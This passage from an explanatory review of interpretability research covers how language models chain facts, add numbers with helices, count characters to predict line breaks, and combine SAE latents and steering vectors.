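"Texas" also becomes readable at the last token, "is", three layers before "Austin" does. Swapping the state there produced the new capital in at most 8 percent of American pairs, and in the Dallas question it made the model answer "California". A probe would have found the state at both tokens, although the model computes the capital mainly from the copy at "Dallas". As with echo features, a researcher who edited only the copy at "is" might have concluded that the state didn't matter.

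### What the arrows leave out

The second step needs more than "Texas", because the state could also lead to its governor or its largest city. In Llama 3.1 8B, *ADAG* (2026) grouped the parts of the model that contribute to the answer and steered each group separately. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, with 93 percent probability, as if the model had stopped at the state. "Texas" and "capital" therefore act together to produce "Austin". The vector that turned countries into their capitals in GPT-2 is one simple way to do this.

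One feature can also lead to several others. According to Anthropic, once a form of "France" is active in Claude, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

The middle step seems common for questions of this type. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automatic method that found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely.

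But "Texas" in these diagrams is a label for a group of latents. An *attribution graph* shows which latents excite or inhibit which others on a given prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) started with a 1,182-latent graph for the Dallas question and sorted 458 of the latents into eight groups, such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Swapping groups between states changed the answer as intended in 72.8 percent of 2,450 pairs. The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin is therefore a good summary of a more complicated computation.

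Single directions also work less well for many ordinary words. When Zahedi and colleagues asked for antonyms or French translations, J-lens swaps almost never worked, but copying the new word's whole vector worked in 80 to 88 percent of cases. They suspect that a word with many meanings has no consistent direction until the context makes clear which meaning applies.

A direction can have a large effect even if it makes up little of the activation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, Gurnee, Sofroniew and others at Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The model answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the J-lens directions, it answered "Rugby".

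They then split whole concept vectors into a part made from 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they rescaled both parts to the same size, swapping the first brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. Some of this advantage arises because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. Still, a method designed to reconstruct as much of the activation as possible, like a sparse autoencoder, could easily miss the part with the greatest effect on the answer.

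The same researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied an unrelated sentence. The J-lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. This looks like another chain, but the readings don't show how the model gets from nine to seven.

### Adding angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent numbers mainly by angles. A model could instead represent a number by the strength of a single direction, so that adding the vectors for 7 and 5 would give the vector for 12.

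On a clock with ten hours, the hours are 36 degrees apart. The number a is at the angle α = 36° × a, and its vector is (cos α, sin α). For example, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. The position depends only on the number's last digit, so 12 and 2 are both at 72 degrees.

Adding the vectors for 7 and 5 gives (−0.309, −0.951) + (−1, 0) = (−1.309, −0.951). This points to 216 degrees, the position of 6, which is the average of the two numbers, not their sum. As with the months, the model instead has to rotate the vector for a by β, the angle of b.

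A rotation by β turns (1, 0) into (cos β, sin β) and (0, 1) into (−sin β, cos β). The vector for a is cos α times the first of these starting vectors plus sin α times the second, so the rotation turns it into

cos α (cos β, sin β) + sin α (−sin β, cos β)

Its two coordinates are

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = cos α sin β + sin α cos β

For 7 and 5, the cosine and sine of the summed angle are (−0.309)(−1) − (−0.951)(0) = 0.309 and (−0.309)(0) + (−0.951)(−1) = 0.951. These are the coordinates of the vector for 2, the last digit of 12.

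The formulas multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, whereas a residual stream only adds. An MLP can get products from sums because its neurons are nonlinear. For example,

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

so neurons that squared their inputs could compute the product exactly. Neurons in language models apply other functions and would have to approximate it.

### A helix inside language models

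Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered correctly 80.5, 77.2 and 98 percent of the time, respectively. In each model, nine quantities described the vector for a number a well: a itself, and the cosine and sine of its position on clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this structure a generalised helix. The line complements the clocks by distinguishing numbers such as 32 and 132, which share a position on the hundred-hour clock.

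To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a problem with the wrong first number, such as 30 + 5 instead of 7 + 5. They then replaced the vector at that number with the helix's prediction for 7 and measured how much the model's score for 12 rose. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for each replacement:

| Replacement | Rise in the score of the correct answer |
|---|---|
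| The actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix preserved about 86 percent of the effect of the actual vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. But for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the principal components preserved more of the effect than the helix did.

GPT-J adds the two numbers in stages. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to produce a helix for the sum, and the later MLPs turn that helix into scores for possible answers. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 account for about 84 percent of the heads' combined effect.

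Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication, so it remains uncertain whether the MLPs use the trigonometric formulas. They mention a rival method, which researchers found in small networks and named "Pizza", that starts from the average angle. Doubling the example's average of 216 degrees gives 432 degrees, which is the same angle as 72. But the vectors for opposite numbers, such as 7 and 2, cancel when added, so a network needs other clocks to handle them.

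The evidence for a helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama than in the other two models. Nikankin and others argue that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in single neurons rather than one algorithm. The helix and heuristics accounts may partly overlap, since a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 2 would fit both.

### One adder for numbers and variables

The boundary between adding vectors and computing with them is easier to see in a small network. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?". The sums wrap around at 59, so 40 + 30 is 11.

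The first layer's attention copies each variable's name onto the number assigned to it, and copies the names in the question onto the final token. The second layer finds the numbers whose names match, much as attention matched binding vectors in language models, and copies those numbers to the final token. By then, the vector that enters the MLP is almost exactly

OV(a) + OV(b)

where OV is the fixed matrix that attention applies to whatever it copies. The same vector appears whether the question is "3 + 4" or "b + 4" with b equal to 3.

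When Exoo and colleagues gave these vector sums directly to the MLP, without the rest of the network, its output was correct for 99.94 percent of the 3,481 number pairs, or all but about two. Linear probes could recover the answer after the MLP but not before it. Vector addition combines the two operands, and the MLP then computes their sum. Its neurons process the operands as angles, as in earlier studies of clock arithmetic. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a clock, so their vectors never cancel completely.

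Sharing one adder helps the network generalise. Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30 percent of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was withheld, c + 3 with c equal to 1 was withheld too. The network answered 99.4 percent of the withheld sums correctly, and 99.6 percent when variables appeared in positions where they had never occurred in training.

The network learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables. This analysis covers one training run of a simplified transformer with a single attention head per layer. Large models may not separate the two skills so neatly.

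### Features with more than one dimension

The ten-hour clock is an example of a *multidimensional feature*, which needs two or more coordinates and does not split into a separate feature for each. On a circle, the cosine x and sine y always satisfy x² + y² = 1, so neither can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Engels and others used the term for the circles on which language models place days and months. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) notes that Engels and others also gave causal evidence that models use these circles.

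The seven days of the week could also be seven ordinary features that happen to form a ring. In his July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah suggests checking for representations that fall between them. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous feature.

Olah's conditions for linearity still restrict the shape of such a feature. Scaling a vector must change only the feature's intensity, so different values must have vectors that point in different directions. A number line through zero breaks this rule, because doubling the vector for 10 gives the vector for 20. A clock follows the rule, because doubling (0.309, 0.951), the vector for 2, gives a longer vector that still points to 2. The feature can combine with others by addition if the plane of the circle is nearly at right angles to them.

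Placing many values on one circle also makes neighbouring values hard to tell apart. On a hundred-hour clock, neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart, so their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.998. On a ten-hour clock, the same neighbours are 36 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.81. A model that combines clocks can keep nearby numbers distinguishable and still represent their overall order. Olah warns that researchers could mistake the smaller dimensions of such a curve for noise, even though the model can't separate the values without them.

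### Counting characters to the end of a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curve of this type in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width, such as old emails or court rulings. In one of their prompts, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit in the remaining eight. The model correctly predicts a new line.

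A language model receives text only as tokens, whose lengths in characters it has to learn. To predict where a line of fixed-width text will break, it must count the characters already in the line, infer the line width from earlier lines, estimate how many more characters fit, and compare that number with the length of the next word.

After the second layer, a weighted sum of the activations predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95 percent of their variance. An accurate linear readout therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the count along a single direction.

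Gurnee and colleagues also found ten latents in a large sparse dictionary that respond to different parts of the line. One responds from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents are active, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. The researchers compare these latents to place cells, animal neurons that each respond to a particular location. The ranges widen at higher counts, as they do when animals judge quantities. Together, the ten latents reproduce the whole curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

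The model uses this curve. Removing its subspace from an early layer made predictions much worse when the next token was a new line, and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the one for another count could change whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions of the subspace was enough.

A curve through six dimensions is a compromise between using one direction for all the counts and using a separate direction for each. With one direction, the vector for 150 characters would have to be very long for neighbouring counts to remain distinguishable, and the normalisation in transformers would remove most of the differences in length. Separate directions for all 150 counts would take up far too many dimensions. The curve separates nearby counts without making any vector very long, but it causes some interference because distant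 parts of it come slightly closer together again.

Several attention heads build the curve together. Each estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the previous line break, at about four characters per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line from the origin, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

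### Rotating one curve against another

The model must next compare the character count with the line width. MLPs had to obtain products indirectly to add angles, but attention multiplies vectors as part of its normal operation. The score between two tokens is a dot product, and for two angles this is

(cos α, sin α) · (cos β, sin β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β)

A dot product therefore compares two positions on a circle. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If an attention head first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the score is

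cos(100° − 84° − 10°) = cos 6° = 0.995

The score is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. With 30 characters left, it would be cos 50°, or 0.64. If count and width were each represented by a strength along a line, the head would multiply them, and the product would keep rising with either number instead of peaking at a particular difference between them.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the actual curves. Before a head applies its matrices, the vectors for count and line width are only weakly aligned (cosine similarity of at most about 0.25). Afterwards, the vector for each count aligns almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the end of the line is near.

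The model can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17 using one such head, because the head's output is similar in both cases. Other heads use different rotations and are most precise at other distances. The sum of the heads' outputs is a curve in two dimensions that separates all the relevant distances.

The earlier steps needed curves, but the final one is simpler. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in subspaces that are nearly at right angles. A readout can subtract the characters remaining from the word length and predict a new line if the result is positive. In the "aluminum" example, the result is 10 − 8 = 2. A linear boundary of this type, fitted to average activations, predicted line breaks in real examples with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

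Gurnee and colleagues also used their explanation to find a way to make the model err. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" in files that list changes to computer code, where "@@" can mark a new starting point for the count. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the predicted line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones came mostly from code, and many of them also diverted the heads' attention. Predicting an error in a new situation supports the explanation more strongly than fitting past examples would.

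### New directions for position

In this computation, the model represents the number of characters so far in the line on one curve and the line width on another. Attention heads convert these into a third code, for the characters remaining, in a different small subspace. As in matrix binding, a head's output can point in new directions even when it carries related information. Other steps refine an existing code rather than create a new one, as when the second layer sharpens the first layer's character count.

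A word can also have different directions at different stages. Zahedi and colleagues compared the direction that makes a token output a word with the word's J-lens direction, which is better suited to changing what later tokens read. The two had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. The output direction worked from early layers for changing "Paris" to "Tokyo" at the last token, but the J-lens direction worked much better for replacing France with Japan earlier in the text, where the model still had to compute the capital. Anyone editing activations therefore needs to know where a feature is and what the next step reads, as well as which word describes the feature.

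A fixed vector per token also can't represent position, since the same word can appear anywhere on a line. Adler, Byers and Crovella compared the output of attention heads with their average output for the same kinds of token across a large collection of text. Heads that track position were among those whose output differed notably from the average. The averages predicted how a token's mean vector changes through the layers, but they were not enough to explain computations that depend on a particular text, such as tracking position.

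### Curves and discrete features

The line-break study supports part of Bricken's worry that discrete features might be hard to distinguish in a continuous space. Each of the ten latents responds to a range of counts, and the ranges overlap. The count itself isn't sparse, because every token in a line has one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that its subspace is therefore less likely to share dimensions with many other features. The individual latents are sparse, since only two or three of the ten are active at a time.

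But the discrete description is also useful. The ten latents capture nearly all of the curve, and similar families appeared in dictionaries of different sizes. Some latents split by line width, but the larger dictionaries did not simply divide the count into smaller and smaller ranges. The latents also helped Gurnee and colleagues find the mechanism. The researchers had first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary and made little progress, partly because their probes did not separate the current count from the line width.

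The discrete description makes a simple operation look complicated. If ten latents cover the count and another ten cover the line width, a head can have up to 100 interactions between them, while the geometric description needs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". The geometric description is also limited, because they could draw the curve only after they knew which variable to measure. For the steps that involved word meanings, they relied on the discrete features alone.

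Automatic labels may not help much in finding such variables. T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found latents with similar hill-shaped responses to position, but their automatic labels often did not describe their role in counting. It also found that a model's size alone did not determine how well it predicted line breaks.

It is less clear whether the curves are continuous in Bricken's full sense, with meaningful behaviour at every point. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers left out when fitting the helix still fell in suitable places between the others, which suggests a regular curve. But character counts are whole numbers, and Gurnee and colleagues intervened with averages for counts that actually occur, so their experiments do not establish how the model would behave at a point between 42 and 43 characters.

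The curves also occupy only a small part of activation space. A model can add a point on the count curve to a direction for the planned next word, just as it adds two ordinary features. The claim that activations are sums of features therefore still holds in these examples, provided that some of the terms are points on curves. But a list of separate on/off features would leave out how the model compares a count with a line width.

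## Switching features on and off together: do their effects add?

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for a day to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers held an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at a very high value, which made the model bring up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. This is steering with a single feature, but most explanations of a model's behaviour involve several, so it matters whether we can predict their combined effect from what each does alone.

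It isn't enough that the features' vectors add up in the residual stream. Suppose that "Texas" and "capital" each have a strength of 0 or 1, and that the later layers compute the score for "Austin" as

Texas + capital + 2 × ReLU(Texas + capital − 1)

Either feature alone raises the score by 1, but both together raise it by 4, because the ReLU neuron activates only when both are present. The effects would add exactly if everything after the residual stream were a weighted sum plus a constant, but the remaining layers of a transformer contain attention, MLP neurons and normalisation, which are all nonlinear.

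### The additivity residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the effects of latents in real models depart from simple addition. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token position. They subtracted the contributions of some of these latents from the activation vector, left the rest of the vector unchanged and ran the rest of the model. They then recorded a numerical measure of the output, such as how much more likely the correct verb form was than the incorrect one.

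Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and his co-authors tried a random sample of 384 for each prompt. They fitted two formulas to 256 of the results and tested them on the other 128. The first-order formula has a constant and one number for each latent, 17 in all. The pairwise formula adds a number for each of the 120 pairs.

The *additivity residual* is the share of the variation in the output that the best first-order formula leaves unexplained. In the Austin example there are only four subsets, and the best first-order formula is −0.5 + 2 × Texas + 2 × capital:

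| Latents kept | Score for "Austin" | First-order prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Texas | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Capital | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The average squared error is 0.25. The scores have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so the residual is 0.25/2.25, or 0.11. The pairwise formula Texas + capital + 2 × Texas × capital fits all four scores exactly, so its residual is 0.

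The residual can be small even when two features interact strongly. If the score is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, neither feature has any effect alone, yet the residual is only one third. The residual reaches 1 if the score is high when exactly one feature is present and low otherwise, because no first-order formula can explain any of that variation.

The first-order formula is fitted to combinations of latents as well as single ones, an advantage that a researcher may not have. In the Austin example, someone who measured each feature alone and added the results would predict a score of 2 for both together, while the fitted formula predicts 3.5 and the true value is 4.

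### Sixteen latents at a time

Ma and colleagues studied six behaviours, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. They used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, and ran further tests on four smaller models. The median residual over prompts was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. Nonlinear networks are expected to leave some residual, so its size is more informative. In the later layers used for the main comparison, the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so a first-order formula explained roughly 92 to 98 percent of the variation on a typical prompt.

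Effects were less additive at earlier layers. For three behaviours in the three main models, the residuals at the earliest layers tested were between 0.11 and 0.28, and they fell towards the last layers in eight of the nine cases. For name copying in Mistral, the residual fell from 0.18 to 0.02. An edit near the end of the model passes through fewer nonlinear steps, which probably explains part of the decrease.

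Removal effects were also more additive for the SAE's own latents than for arbitrary divisions of the same subspace. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, which had the same sum and lay in the same subspace. The latents had the lower median residual in all 18 combinations of main model and behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, it was 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the mixtures. Other gaps were tiny. For comparing numbers in the same model, the residuals were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the latents had a lower residual than the typical mixture on only 54 percent of prompts.

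This is better evidence for SAE latents than readable labels are, because it depends on how the rest of the model responds to the latents. But random mixtures are a weak baseline. A stronger test would compare the latents with those from other dictionaries, or repeat the experiment on an untrained network, where SAEs can also find latents that are easy to explain.

A dictionary can reproduce activations accurately even if its latents' effects don't add. In six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, the reconstruction error on a prompt was almost no help in predicting how well a first-order formula would work for choosing between subsets. The additivity residual was a better predictor, but its correlations with the two kinds of mistake measured were only 0.2 to 0.43.

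### What pairs explain

Predicting which subsets have the largest effect only requires getting their order right. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured *rank fidelity*, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the subsets kept back for testing, where 1 is a perfect match. It averaged 0.9782 for the first-order formulas and 0.9959 for the pairwise ones, which did better in all 18 combinations. Adding 120 randomly chosen groups of three latents always gave worse results than adding the 120 pairs, so the improvement did not come simply from having more numbers to fit.

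The high first-order scores agree with the Austin example, where the formula gets every score slightly wrong but ranks them all correctly. The remaining errors matter more when looking for the best subset. The output of the subset that the first-order formula ranked highest fell short of the true best by 2.7 percent of the range on average. Adding pairs to the formula reduced the average shortfall to 0.5 percent.

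These results cover only edits to the 16 strongest latents at one token position in one layer. Other latents are often active too, and copies of the same information may exist elsewhere. Each random subset also removes about half of the 16 latents, which may produce states that the model would never reach on its own.

Whether effects add also depends on the size of the edit. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. Most smooth functions look nearly linear over small enough steps, so the effects of large edits may not add even when those of small edits nearly do.

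### Steering with several vectors

Ma and colleagues also tested 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer. They added 1,024 subsets of these directions to the model and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The first-order formula left 64 percent of the variation unexplained, and the pairwise formula left 39 percent. Rank fidelity was 0.5874 with the first-order formula and 0.7790 with the pairwise formula.

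Steering was thus much less additive than removing latents that were already active. One reason may be that a vector added at layer 12 changes the state to which the next vector is added at layer 14. Accuracy also counts only right and wrong answers, so steering has no effect on a question's score until it is strong enough to change the model's choice. Including pairs in the formula raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it in four of the 14 subjects, including law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. With only 100 questions per subject, a formula with 137 numbers may partly fit noise.

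People who steer models usually want only to make several changes appear at once, such as a formal tone and short sentences, not to predict the exact joint effect. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested such combinations with vectors for 36 writing styles. They made each vector by subtracting a model's average activation on text without the style from its average on text with it.

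Even with a single vector, bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest styles to produce in both models tested, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Rhyme mainly affects the end of each line, whereas steering pushes every token in the same direction. When Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four vectors, each style became weaker as they added more, and increasing the steering strength made the text less coherent. They tried four methods, including making the vectors perpendicular before adding them and adding each at a different layer, but none avoided the problem. Two of the methods average the vectors, so each of four vectors contributes only a quarter as much as it would alone, unless the experimenter raises the overall strength.

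Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They note that one earlier group largely failed when it summed several vectors into one, while another succeeded in combining two instructions at different layers. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and their vectors included ones for the language of the answer and for conciseness. Language vectors worked best in earlier layers and conciseness vectors in middle ones. When Kang and colleagues added each vector at its own best layer, two usually worked together, and three sometimes did.

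They also found that combinations worked better when the vectors were nearly at right angles. This could help because such vectors interfere less with each other. Suppose someone adds two vectors of length 1, each with a strength of 4. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, a readout along either direction will give 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.2, which may be too strong. If it is −0.5, the readout will give only 2. Combining language and conciseness became less reliable in later layers, where their vectors were more similar. But three attributes form only three pairs, so the evidence for a general rule about angles is limited.

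A successful combination may still make the answer worse. In one of Kang and colleagues' successful examples, they asked a model to explain how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is, while steering it towards short answers in German. The model produced a few words of ungrammatical German about preventing infection and left out herd immunity.

The two studies differ enough that both could be right. Kang and colleagues combined fewer attributes and searched layers at four depths of each model, while Subbiah and colleagues considered only layers 16 and 20 and combined styles that may compete for the same words. Using orthogonal vectors and adding them at separate layers can limit interference where the vectors enter the stream, but the MMLU-Pro results show that this doesn't ensure that later layers process them independently.

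### Yellow shovels and lost latents

The experiments so far edit features and observe the output. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) instead combines words in the input and observes the SAE's latents. If "shovel" activates one set of latents and "yellow" another, "yellow shovel" should activate roughly both sets, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

They first checked that an SAE can behave this way. They generated artificial activations by adding known feature vectors, trained SAEs on them, and compared the latents activated by two features combined to those activated by each alone. Suppose one feature activates latents 3 and 8 and another activates 5 and 9. If the combination activates only 3, 5 and 9, it matches three of the four expected latents, for a score of 0.75. With 10 to 100 features in 50 dimensions, the scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. In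 1,000 dimensions, the match was poor when the SAE had far fewer latents than features, but improved sharply with more latents.

To test language models, Bolik and his co-authors wrote 200 sequences of sentences. Each sequence starts with a plain sentence such as "This is a shovel." and adds adjectives one at a time, up to five. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the latents active at the noun in the plain sentence were off at the noun in the longer one. More adjectives switched off more latents, and the losses were often larger in deeper layers. The same general pattern appeared in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

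Some of this loss is inevitable in Top-K SAEs, where each newly active latent has to displace another, but the main results come from other types of SAE. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, lost latents at broadly similar rates. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer of the same prompt, so the model may have used this information before it disappeared from the noun.

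The lost latents were also rarely pushed far below zero. Among those active earlier, about 80 percent received an input close to zero at the noun, as if the feature had faded. This matters because the measure treats a latent that drops from 0.1 to 0 like one that drops from 10 to 0, so the loss of information could be smaller than 20 to 60 percent. Some latents should also turn off, such as one for "noun directly after *a*", which applies to "a shovel" but not to "a yellow shovel".

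The artificial data was constructed so that combining features meant adding vectors. In a language model, attention and MLPs process "yellow" and "shovel" together before the SAE receives the result. The vector for "yellow shovel" may still be a sum of features, but those features need not be the features of "yellow" plus those of "shovel". Research that treats the set of active latents as a description of a concept has to account for this. Bolik and colleagues also found that the overlap between two words' sets of active latents was barely related to human judgements of typicality, such as the view that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

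### Dictionaries that multiply features

If features interact, a dictionary could include the interactions. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the usual SAE encoder but gave the decoder extra terms for pairs and triples of latents:

x̂ = constant + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ

Each f is a latent's activation and each d is a direction. The first sum is an ordinary SAE. The second adds a direction dᵢⱼ when latents i and j are both active, scaled by the product of their activations. The latents for "star" and "coffee" could then together represent Starbucks without a separate latent for the company. The second sum is related to Smolensky's tensor product, but compressed.

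The SAEs had 16,384 latents, which form about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a direction for each. PolySAE therefore computes a small number of weighted sums of the latents, such as 64, squares them and turns the results into directions. Squaring a sum produces products of its terms, as in the addition of angles. The extra terms enlarge the SAE for GPT-2 Small by only about 3 percent.

Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four models with up to about 2 billion parameters. In one test, a classifier used a single latent to sort texts by properties such as topic or language. The average F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, was about 66 with ordinary SAEs and 75 with PolySAE. The gain was about 12 points for GPT-2 Small but only 3 for Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested, so it may not carry over to larger models.

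The reconstruction error hardly changed, and was slightly higher in several cases. If activations contained large products of features that an ordinary SAE can't represent, the extra terms should have reduced the error. The better classification scores suggest instead that the extra terms change what the ordinary latents learn, perhaps by capturing some of the variation between contexts that those latents would otherwise have to represent.

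Koromilas and colleagues also tested whether the pair terms only reflect which latents tend to occur together. The strength of a pair's interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two latents were active at the same time (a correlation of 0.06). The correlation was 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE latents, but covariance is itself close to a measure of co-occurrence. The low correlation for pair terms rules out co-occurrence as a simple explanation, but it doesn't show that the interactions are meaningful, since random numbers would also give a correlation near zero. A language model rated 12 percent of 70,000 interacting pairs as highly interpretable as combinations of their parts.

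The PolySAE steering test supports plain addition more than it supports products. For each of 27 concepts, the test added the directions of two latents, dᵢ + dⱼ, to GPT-2 without the interaction direction dᵢⱼ, and measured whether the combined concept became more likely. With the latents for "Canada" and "oil", GPT-2 named the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. This result shows that PolySAE learned useful individual latents, and any further interaction came from GPT-2's later layers.

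In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) makes the stronger claim that networks store how features combine as well as which features are present. He trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with an additional network that reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3 percent using weighted sums and products of the latents.

Most of that improvement comes from the weighted sums rather than the products. When Claflin replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, the weighted sums alone reduced the disturbance to the model's predictions by 50.9 percent. Adding the products increased the reduction only to 51.9 percent. An ordinary decoder also computes a weighted sum of latents, so it could in principle learn the linear part of the correction. Claflin acknowledges that much larger SAEs might capture part of what his extra network finds.

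His evidence for an effect on behaviour comes from one "integration feature", which he selected from 7,500 because it responded strongly to combinations of formality and emotion. He fixed its value at several levels and measured how the scores of formal, casual, emotional and neutral words changed. The effects of formality and emotion did not simply add (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). This is weak evidence because it comes from one selected feature and short lists of words.

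Claflin worked alone on a single layer of one model, whereas Koromilas and colleagues tested several models and kinds of SAE. The two projects are independent, but the designers of each method also tested it. The projects differ more in their conclusions than in their reconstruction results, since products of latents contributed little in both. Ma and colleagues measured interactions that arise later, when the rest of the model processes the sum, and a better dictionary for the activations would not by itself describe them.

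## Single neurons re-examined: is the code as overlapping as was thought?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several seemingly unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the American AI startup Goodfire argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main meaning, and that he and much of the field misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

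### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, Olah and others used it in a 2020 paper as an example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles, gives the standard reading that the neuron also responds to cat legs and that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature that would explain its responses.

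Cammarata now thinks the cat faces and car fronts do have something in common. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle, so he describes the neuron as a detector of V shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, and reports that rounded shapes push the neuron's activity in the opposite direction.

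These extra cases are better evidence for the V-shape account than the label is, because a neuron that detects cats and cars would not be expected to fire for the corner of a pool table, while one that detects V shapes would. But they don't show that the V shape is the whole explanation, and cat legs fit it less obviously than cat faces do. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata also revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. One could test this by comparing the neuron's response to a cat's face with its response to an equally sharp V that isn't part of an animal or car. If the response to the cat's face were much stronger, "V shape" would be only part of the description.

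The essay reports more than a hundred neurons of this kind in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. Cammarata suggests that researchers overlooked them because they described neurons with lists of nouns. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks himself how he would describe it without using groups of nouns.

### Offshoots or packing

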